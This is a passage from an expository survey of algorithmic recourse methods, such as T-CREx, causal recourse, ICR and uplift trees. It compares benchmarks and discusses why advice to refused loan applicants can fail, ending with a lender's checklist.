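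A recommended range is easier to meet than a single value, but people can't always act on it. For one Californian district, the method raised the predicted house price by increasing the number of rooms from 703 to at least 2,132 and the number of bedrooms from 202 to at least 214, with the same population. Nobody could follow that advice, because it would mean adding more than 1,400 rooms.

*Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2024) presents T-CREx, which adds a second set of rules, called metarules, to show which advice applies to whom. T-CREx trains a decision tree to imitate the classifier and keeps the largest boxes (combinations of attribute ranges) in which, for example, 90 per cent of records get the desired decision. It assigns each person the box that requires the fewest attribute changes, or the box containing more records if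 there is a tie. Metarules then describe the people assigned to each box. On American income data, T-CREx produced two rules and five metarules, which fit on one small diagram.

Bewley and colleagues compared T-CREx with AReS and two other rule methods on nine data sets. With a 99 per cent threshold, T-CREx gave the most accurate rules on eight of them. It produced all its answers for every data set in under five seconds in total, whereas AReS took close to a minute per person on one credit data set.

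T-CREx has no list of stable attributes, however. In a diabetes example, 12 of 23 patients got the rule "glucose at most 139.5 and age at most 30.5". Seven of the 12 were over 30, and six of those seven met the glucose condition, so the only change that would satisfy the rule was lowering their age, which is impossible. Bewley and colleagues acknowledge the problem and think it can be fixed without major changes.

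### Benchmarks by other researchers

Researchers who test their own methods choose the data and settings, so broader comparisons are useful. Guidotti (2022), in *Counterfactual explanations and how to find them*, tested methods on four data sets about people and two classifiers, a random forest and a neural network, using 100 people for each combination of data set and classifier. The methods included optimisers, nearest neighbours, Keane and Smyth's case-based method and a decision tree that imitates the classifier.

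For one applicant, a 24-year-old who wanted a loan over 20 months and whom the neural network refused, the methods found these changes, among others:

| Method | Change that reversed the refusal |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | a loan over 33 months |
| Brute-force search | no telephone |
| Case-based | lower savings, a different length of employment and no telephone |
| Imitating decision tree | a senior or highly qualified job, no known property, more loans at the bank, instalment plans with shops and no telephone |
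| DiCE | a larger and longer loan, higher instalments, longer residence and being 35 |
| Wachter and colleagues' method | none found |

Guidotti had marked age as stable, but DiCE changed it anyway. In the same German data, Ustun and colleagues' program advised a woman to get a telephone. Neither recommendation has much to do with repaying a loan, and both show how much recourse depends on the particular classifier.

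Across all the tests of published software, the case-based method, DiCE and brute-force search usually found most of the counterfactuals that Guidotti requested. Three optimisers, including Wachter and colleagues' method, often found none. Only brute-force search and the case-based method returned a notable share of changes that people could make. However, the case-based method was the least stable, so two similar people could get quite different advice.

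Furman and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2026, with 14 methods on 18 data sets. Keane and Smyth's method produced positions farther from the person than the optimisers' but closest to real records. The rule methods did much worse than in their inventors' tests. AReS's advice worked for only 17 per cent of people in the income data, and T-CREx had very low success rates.

Furman and colleagues attribute the AReS result to the method's search for one fixed change that suits very different people. They don't explain the T-CREx result, but Ana's case suggests a reason. T-CREx checks its boxes on existing records, and the box "under 30 with debt below 10" would pass because the lender's formula approves 100 per cent of the records in it. Ana could enter that box by paying off 3 thousand and still be refused.

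The benchmark isn't neutral on PPCEF, which came out among the best for realistic changes. Two of the benchmark's authors helped to develop PPCEF, and both the method and the benchmark's measure of realism use a normalising flow, a model of how common each combination of values is. The benchmark also reports methods for individuals, groups and whole populations separately, so most of its rankings don't compare methods across these categories.

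None of the 14 methods, and none of the methods in Guidotti's test, mines action rules. Sýkora and Kliegr measured only running time and the number of rules. The closest to a common test is Sikora and colleagues' experiment with SCARI. They used a separate classifier to evaluate the changed records, but they ran no recourse method on the same data.

### What people make of the advice

Rawal and Lakkaraju showed 21 people the recourse offered by a biased classifier, which required people of one race to change twice as many attributes. Some saw an AReS summary, and the others saw averages of individual recourse. After the researchers excluded one disputed answer, nine of the ten people who saw the summary noticed the bias, and seven described it correctly. Two of the ten who saw the averages noticed the bias, and none described it correctly.

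The difference is large even for so few people, but the set-up helped AReS. The biased classifier was itself a two-level set of rules, exactly the form in which AReS writes its summaries. In a follow-up with 36 people, the researchers used ordinary classifiers:

| Classifier | Noticed the bias: summary, averages | Described it: summary, averages |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 88.9%, 44.4% | 55.6%, 11.1% |
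| Logistic regression | 88.9%, 88.9% | 66.7%, 44.4% |

The individual recourse came from linear approximations, which suit logistic regression much better than a neural network. The averages may therefore have failed in the other tests partly because the individual recourse was poor. In all these studies, the participants looked for bias as an auditor would, and none of them had to decide whether to save money or pay off a debt.

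Bewley and colleagues cite two other user studies. Warren and colleagues (2023) suggest that group counterfactuals can increase non-experts' trust and understanding. Tompkins and colleagues (2022) found that too many options can make an explanation harder to understand. Ana could probably follow the three lines on her list, but thirty might be too many.

### Which method for which situation

For an applicant who wants a decision reversed, exact recourse is the obvious choice if the lender will run it on its actual classifier. The lender should list several options and add a margin. A margin of one point would change Ana's cheapest option from saving 2 thousand to saving 3 thousand.

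An applicant who also wants to avoid defaulting needs evidence about outcomes. A past borrower who repaid, and whom the classifier would approve, is a better target than the nearest point across the cut-off, provided that borrower's neighbours mostly repaid too. For Ana, that borrower is record 6. If 7 thousand is too much for her, the lender could show her both targets and explain that 2 thousand is enough for approval but that borrowers near that target mostly defaulted.

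A company that wants to keep its customers usually has a handful of offers and many customers who could receive them. A prepared list with an influence table suits this case well, as does a decision tree with a limit on the number of campaigns. Recourse may not address the company's problem, since the company doesn't need to reverse its own prediction.

Action rules make more sense when there are outcomes but no decision to reverse, as with the software files in the CounterACT study, and when nobody yet knows what to try. They work best as a source of ideas for someone who knows the field. Subgroup rules are enough if the organisation only needs to know whom to approach.

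An auditor could start with a rule summary, because it can show a difference between groups that would be hard to see in hundreds of individual lists. Before accusing anyone, the auditor should check the finding with exact recourse for individual people, because a summary may be wrong for many of the people it covers and leave others without a recommendation.

Sometimes no permitted change gets the person approved, and then neither finding the nearest case nor using a better cost function will help. The lender has to change something itself, for example by offering a smaller loan or accepting a guarantor. Of these methods, only a prepared list that includes such options will produce that recommendation.

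## Checking whether the recommended change would work

People with high savings repay their loans more often than people with low savings. But if Ana borrows 2 thousand from a friend and puts it in her savings account, she may be no more likely to repay the lender.

None of the methods can show by itself that a recommended change would work. Most learn from records of how people differ from one another, and recourse uses a classifier built from such records. Plans mined from logs of past actions come closer, because the logs record changes that people made.

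A recommendation to Ana can make any of three claims, and evidence for one of them doesn't carry over to the others.

| Claim | What supports it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The present classifier will approve her | exact recourse, or any method that runs the classifier on the changed record | run the classifier on her new record, including everything else the change would alter |
| She will be more likely to repay | past outcomes (weakly), action logs, a causal model, comparisons of similar people with and without the change | offer the change to a random half of similar borrowers and compare repayment |
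| The lender will still approve her when she returns | a safety margin, a forecast, a written promise, or a change that really makes her a better borrower | run old advice through every new version of the classifier |

### When one change causes another

Exact recourse guarantees that the lender's formula approves savings of 5 and debt of 12, but not that Ana can reach 5 while her debt stays at 12. For example, she might pay off five hundred less of her debt for every extra thousand she saves.

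Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, deal with such links through a structural causal model. This is a set of equations that give each attribute's value in terms of the attributes that cause it, plus a remainder for everything the model leaves out. For Ana, one equation would be

debt = ½ × savings + remainder

The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the remainder from her present values, which is 12 − ½ × 3 = 10.5.
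2. Set her savings to the new value, for example 5.
3. Recalculate whatever depends on savings. Her debt becomes ½ × 5 + 10.5 = 13, so the lender would still refuse her.

The program then looks for the easiest action whose combined effects would get her approved. Here she would have to save about 2.7 thousand instead of 2 thousand.

Links between attributes can also make the required outcome easier to reach. In the researchers' example, someone earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, and the lender requires salary + 5 × balance to be at least $225,000. If the two attributes were independent, the applicant would need either a raise of $25,000 or another $5,000 in the bank. But people in this example save 30 per cent of their salary, so a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 is exactly 225,000. Under the researchers' cost measure, which divides each change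 by the attribute's range, this raise is half as hard as putting $5,000 in the bank, though many employees would disagree.

They also tried the method on 50 refused applicants in the German credit data. Advice that ignored the links required 39 per cent more effort on average with logistic regression as the classifier, and 65 per cent more with a decision tree. One 32-year-old man could either wait six years, or wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also slightly shorten the loan's term.

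### When nobody knows the causal model

The lender seldom knows these equations. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that if a change affects other attributes, no amount of data is in general enough to guarantee approval for a particular person without the true equations.

Even a randomised experiment doesn't settle whether a recommended change would work for a particular person. Suppose a lender gives a savings plan to a random half of its applicants, and a year later half of each group has high debt. The plan may have made no difference to anyone, or it may have prevented high debt for everyone who was heading for it and caused high debt for everyone else. Both explanations fit the results, but only under the second would the plan change whether Ana ends up with high debt.

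The lender can still promise a probability, if it knows at least which attributes influence which. One way is to average over many equations that fit the data and leave room for the uncertainty:

expected score − γ × standard deviation of the score ≥ cut-off

A larger γ makes the recommended change more likely to work but also more demanding. Another method, which makes no assumptions about the form of the equations, estimates the average effect of the change on people who match Ana on everything the change can't affect. The result therefore applies to that group on average and may not hold for Ana herself.

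The researchers tested both on simulated loan applicants with seven attributes. With a linear classifier, advice based on a single best guess at the equations worked for 19 or 41 per cent of people, depending on how the guess was made. The probabilistic methods worked for 93 to 100 per cent but required changes 8 to 54 per cent larger. With a random forest, the single guesses worked for 92 and 94 per cent. They probably did so badly with the linear classifier because the smallest change expected to win approval lands exactly on the cut-off, where a tiny error in the equations is enough to cause a refusal. Every method was given the correct diagram of causes, which a real lender would have to get from experts.

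People also don't always follow advice exactly. If Ana saves only 1.9 thousand, the lender refuses her. Amoukou and Brunel cite 2022 work by Pawelczyk and colleagues, who found that most recourse methods are very likely to fail in such cases. Amoukou and Brunel recommend ranges, which leave room for small slips.

### Approval without improvement

Even a perfect model of how savings affect debt would not predict repayment. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance, a change in the classifier's decision, from improvement, a change in the real state of affairs. Their example is a hospital that uses a classifier to turn away untested visitors who probably have Covid. A visitor who takes cough drops may get in, but is just as infectious. Causal recourse as Karimi and colleagues define it could also recommend cough drops,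 because its goal is still to change the classifier's decision.

ICR changes the goal. It looks for the cheapest action *a* that satisfies

P(*Y* = 1 after the action | do(*a*), present values) ≥ γ

*Y* = 1 means the good outcome really occurs, and do(*a*) means that somebody makes the change, rather than already having the new value. ICR only recommends changing causes of the outcome, such as getting vaccinated, so it never recommends cough drops, which don't affect infection.

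Approval then follows with a probability that one can work out. Suppose the classifier approves people whose estimated chance of a good outcome is above *t*, and its estimates are right on average for people who follow the advice. Their average score is then γ. Approved people score at most 1 and refused people at most *t*, so if a share η gets approved, γ can't exceed η + (1 − η)*t*. Rearranged, this is

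η ≥ (γ − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

With a cut-off of 0.5, at least 90 per cent of applicants are approved if the chance of improvement is 95 per cent, but the lower bound falls to 50 per cent if that chance is 75 per cent.

In one of the researchers' simulations, a classifier estimated programming skill partly from people's activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse recommended that everyone work on their GitHub profile, such as by adding commits (saved code changes), but following this advice improved almost nobody's skill. ICR recommended a degree or work experience, which take more effort. The researchers also fitted other classifiers of similar accuracy to the same data. These rarely approved people who had followed the GitHub advice, but they approved people who had followed ICR's advice about as often as the original classifier did.

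The simulations had known causes, but the lender can't tell whether repayment depends on savings or on the steady wage that makes saving possible. If it depends on the wage, Ana should look for steadier work, a change the lender couldn't identify from the columns in its table.

A lender might promise to approve applicants who follow its advice, even when the advice doesn't make them more likely to repay. König and colleagues call this "a binding commitment to misclassification". Without such a promise, applicants risk following the advice and still being refused a loan.

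### More approvals and more mistakes

Recourse can raise a lender's error rate even when people really improve. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, explain that recourse moves refused people to the cut-off, where a good classifier is least certain about them. If the classifier is as accurate as possible and approves anyone with at least an even chance of repaying, then

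new error rate = old error rate + ½ × (share of applicants who follow recourse) − (share who follow it and would have repaid anyway)

This is an increase whenever fewer than half of the followers would have repaid anyway. The researchers illustrate it with two overlapping bell-shaped groups of equal size. For 1,000 applicants, all of whom follow their advice if refused, their formulas give these results:

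| | Loans | Repaid | Defaulted | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recourse | 500 | 438 | 62 | 124, including 62 good borrowers refused |
| Recourse, and people really improve | 1,000 | 688 | 312 | 312 |
| Recourse, and people only look better | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Fokkema and colleagues call recourse harmful in both of the lower rows. That is debatable for the middle row, where each refused person's chance of repaying rose from 12 to 50 per cent and 250 more people repaid a loan. Whether the lender loses depends on its payoffs. If a repaid loan earns 1,000 and a default costs 4,000, as in the guarantor example, the lender loses an average of 1,500 on each borrower with a 50 per cent chance of repaying. But a lender with those payoffs should set its cut-off at 80 per cent, and it would break even on average on people who really reached that level.

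When Wachter and colleagues' method supplied the advice on census income data, the error rates of five neural networks rose from 16 per cent to between 27 and 38 per cent, while that of boosted trees fell from 15 to 5 per cent. Nobody had acted on the advice, so the researchers used a separate classifier to estimate the outcomes. They also assumed that people really improved.

A lender that expects people to follow its advice can raise its approval threshold in advance. If the advice only makes applicants look safer, the best the lender can do is approve the same people it would have approved without recourse, and the others will have made an effort for nothing. If applicants really improve, the same people get loans, but some must become safer borrowers first, so fewer default.

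### Uplift: who does better because of the action

The lender can estimate improvement from data if it compares people who received an action with similar people who did not. Uplift is the difference between them:

uplift(*x*) = P(good outcome | action, *x*) − P(good outcome | no action, *x*)

Here *x* describes a group, such as borrowers under 30 with low savings. If 45 per cent of these borrowers repay with a savings plan and 40 per cent repay without one, the plan's uplift is 5 points. (Sýkora and Kliegr's software also reports a figure called uplift, but for the whole data set.) A customer who would have bought a product anyway has an uplift of zero. The formula measures the effect of the action only if the people who got it are otherwise comparable to those who didn't. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but in old records they usually differ.

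Dasht Bozorgi, Teinemaa and colleagues (2020) combined uplift with action rules in *Process Mining Meets Causal Machine Learning*. They used a log of 31,509 loan applications to a Dutch bank and counted a customer accepting an offer as the good outcome. The bank could change the number of offers, the number of monthly payments, the monthly cost and the size of the first withdrawal. They treated the type and purpose of the loan, the amount requested and the credit score as fixed.

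1. They mined action rules with a minimum support of 3 per cent and a minimum confidence of 55 per cent. This produced 24 rules, which contained 17 different recommendations. In one of them, customers with low credit scores went from declining to accepting when the term went from 6–48 months to 97–120 months.
2. They kept the recommended change from each rule and threw away its conditions, because action rules only show what goes together.
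3. For each change, they grew an uplift tree. An ordinary decision tree splits people so that the outcomes in each branch are as uniform as possible, while an uplift tree looks for the split that most increases the difference between treated people (who received the change) and untreated ones. A penalty discourages splits that send most of the treated people one way, since the two groups would then be hard to compare.
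4. They proposed ranking the resulting groups by net value, *n* × (*u* × *v* − *c*), where *n* is the number of people treated, *u* the uplift, *v* the value of a good outcome and *c* the cost of treating one person.

In an invented example, treating 1,000 customers costs €10 each, and each additional success is worth €500. An uplift of 8 percentage points would give a net value of €30,000, but if the true uplift were 2 points, the net value would be zero.

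The trees left eight actions, each with its own group of customers. Three of them were:

| Change | Customers |
|---|---|
| Lengthen the term from 6–48 months to more than 120 | credit score of 899 to 943 and a first withdrawal below €8,304 |
| Lengthen the term from 6–48 months to 61–96 | credit score below 920, first withdrawal below €8,304, monthly cost above €149, and not taking over an existing loan |
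| Raise the first withdrawal from €7,500–9,895 to €9,896 or more | new customers taking over an existing loan, with a credit score of 825 |

The log came from a 2017 contest, and the winners of one category had recommended longer terms without singling out any customers. In the uplift tree for terms over 120 months, customers whose first withdrawal was above €10,000 gained only 8 points, so the bank might do better not to offer them longer terms.

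The study's only check is the comparison with the contest winners, which is weak because everybody analysed the same log. A tree that searches for the biggest differences will also find some that arose by chance, and a group defined by a credit score of exactly 825 looks like one of these. The penalty can only adjust for differences the bank recorded, and customers who asked for ten years may differ from those who asked for four in ways it didn't record. The rule miner also found nothing about making more offers, because most customers had received only one. An action that the bank has rarely tried can't reach the minimum support, even if it works.

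Dasht Bozorgi and colleagues advise a randomised test before anyone uses the rules. Even a successful test would only show that customers accept more loan offers, and a bank could achieve that by offering loans that are bad for customers or that they don't repay.

### Advice that expires

Ana's circumstances can change while she saves. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) simulates people whose circumstances follow a trend and who act on their advice 50 time steps after receiving it. The stronger the trend, the fewer people are approved, even with methods designed to leave a safety margin. The paper also proves that for any fixed margin, some trend eventually uses it up. Suppose Ana aims for savings of 6 thousand, which gives her a margin of one point, and interest adds a thousand a year to her debt. She loses half a point a year, so the margin is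 gone after two years.

Recomputing the advice when she returns doesn't solve the problem, since the new advice will also take time to follow. De Toni and colleagues suggest computing the advice for the situation she will probably be in when she finishes. This requires a decent forecast, and unless the future is entirely predictable, the method can't give the best advice for a particular person.

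The advice can also stop working if people follow it and the model is then retrained. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes an employer that advises rejected programmers to be more active on GitHub. Some of them install tools that generate commits automatically, so activity is no longer a good sign of skill. After retraining, the employer's classifier may ignore activity.

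The researchers measured this in five artificial settings and in one based on real college data, where a classifier predicts first-year grades. They retrained each classifier on a mixture in which a third of the data came from people who had followed the recommendations. In the college setting, the acceptance rate dropped by nearly 80 per cent for people who had followed ordinary counterfactuals or causal recourse. The rate stayed the same in all six settings for people who had followed ICR's recommendations. The researchers had set the costs so that the lowest-cost change never affected the outcome. The drop therefore shows how badly such advice can fail, but not how often lenders give it.

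Real improvement doesn't always protect people either. In an artificial example from the same paper, half of the applicants have a degree, and 55 per cent of those are qualified. Among applicants without a degree, GitHub activity shows exactly who is qualified. The employer rejects those with neither a degree nor any activity and advises them to get a degree. Only 18 per cent of them are qualified after getting one, because they were the weakest applicants to begin with.

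Suppose the employer retrains on 1,000 records, 200 of them from these new graduates. The other 800 include 400 graduates, 220 of them qualified. Only 36 of the new graduates are qualified, so the data now has 256 qualified people among 600 graduates, or 43 per cent, and the new classifier rejects every graduate, including those who had a degree all along. To prevent this, the employer would have to stop using GitHub activity as an input, which could make the classifier less accurate.

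Advice can fail when applicants compete for limited places, even if the model is not retrained. Suppose the lender can fund only eight loans, and its twelve applicants have the same values as the twelve past borrowers. The formula puts eight of them at or above the cut-off of 0. If the other four follow their advice and reach exactly 0, the lender still funds the original eight, and the four gain nothing from the money they saved. If the four instead reach a score of 1, they tie with a fifth applicant for the last two places, and the applicant with the values of record 10, who scores 0.5, no longer gets a loan.

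Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, therefore chooses both who receives advice and what score they should aim for. Separate targets can make the advice stay valid for more people, but they require more effort from them. If the lender accepts a low or medium success rate, one common target is generally the better trade-off. Ceccon, Radanović and Fabris (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, train a program to give advice that stays valid for a set period while other applicants also adapt. Either approach would keep the lender from giving all four applicants a target that can't work for all of them.

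### Trials with real people

The papers that propose these methods rarely include a trial in which people followed the advice. The pesticide researchers tested DAKAR's advice on a simulator. Ling and colleagues had a control group of real customers but published no figures. Companies often run randomised marketing tests, and doctors run treatment trials, but these usually test an action somebody has already chosen, not a program's choice of action for each person.

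*What if Process Predictions are not followed by Good Recommendations?* (2019) reports a trial that comes close to such a check. UWV, a Dutch benefits agency, analysed its records to find an action that might prevent problems with payments. It then sent some customers information about filling in their income form and compared them with customers who received none. The information did not have the intended effect. The researchers conclude that accurate predictions are wasted without an effective recommendation. They recommend deciding before a test what to record in order to understand a failure, and stopping the test early if the action clearly doesn't work.

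A trial can also end too soon. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large, two-month randomised experiment on an online platform. The platform's recommendation algorithm kept learning from the users' changed behaviour, which eventually outweighed and even reversed the intended effects. A test of only the users' first reactions would have missed this. A lender that retrains its classifier every year should likewise follow people through at least one retraining.

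Ana's lender would need a trial of about 3,000 borrowers, half with a savings plan and half without, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in repayment from 40 to 45 per cent. The lender never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid, so it would have to lend to some of them or run the trial among borrowers who already have loans.

### A checklist for the lender

| Sign that the advice is failing | Likely reason | Who bears the loss | What to record |
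|---|---|---|---|
| People follow the advice and get refused again | the change altered another attribute, or the classifier or the competition changed | the applicant, who saved for nothing | the advice and its date, the version of the classifier, and the person's values on returning |
| Borrowers who followed the advice default more often than others with the same score | they changed the number without becoming safer borrowers | the lender, and the borrower who now has a default on file | which loans came after advice, and how each person made the change |
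| People who followed the advice do no better than similar people who got none | the attribute goes with the good outcome but doesn't cause it | whoever paid for the change | a randomly chosen group that receives no advice |
| An attribute predicts less well after each retraining | many people are changing it because of the advice | applicants still working towards the old target | how well each attribute predicts, separately for people with and without advice |
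| Hardly anyone tries | the change is too hard or too expensive, or the loan is no longer worth it | the applicant, who remains without a loan | the reasons people give, including those who never reapply |

The lender holds nearly all of this information, but it loses little in the first row, so it has the least reason to look for that failure. It could share the risk by printing an expiry date on the advice and promising to honour it until then. If it made Ana such a promise for a year and introduced a new classifier in month ten, the lender would bear the consequences instead of her.
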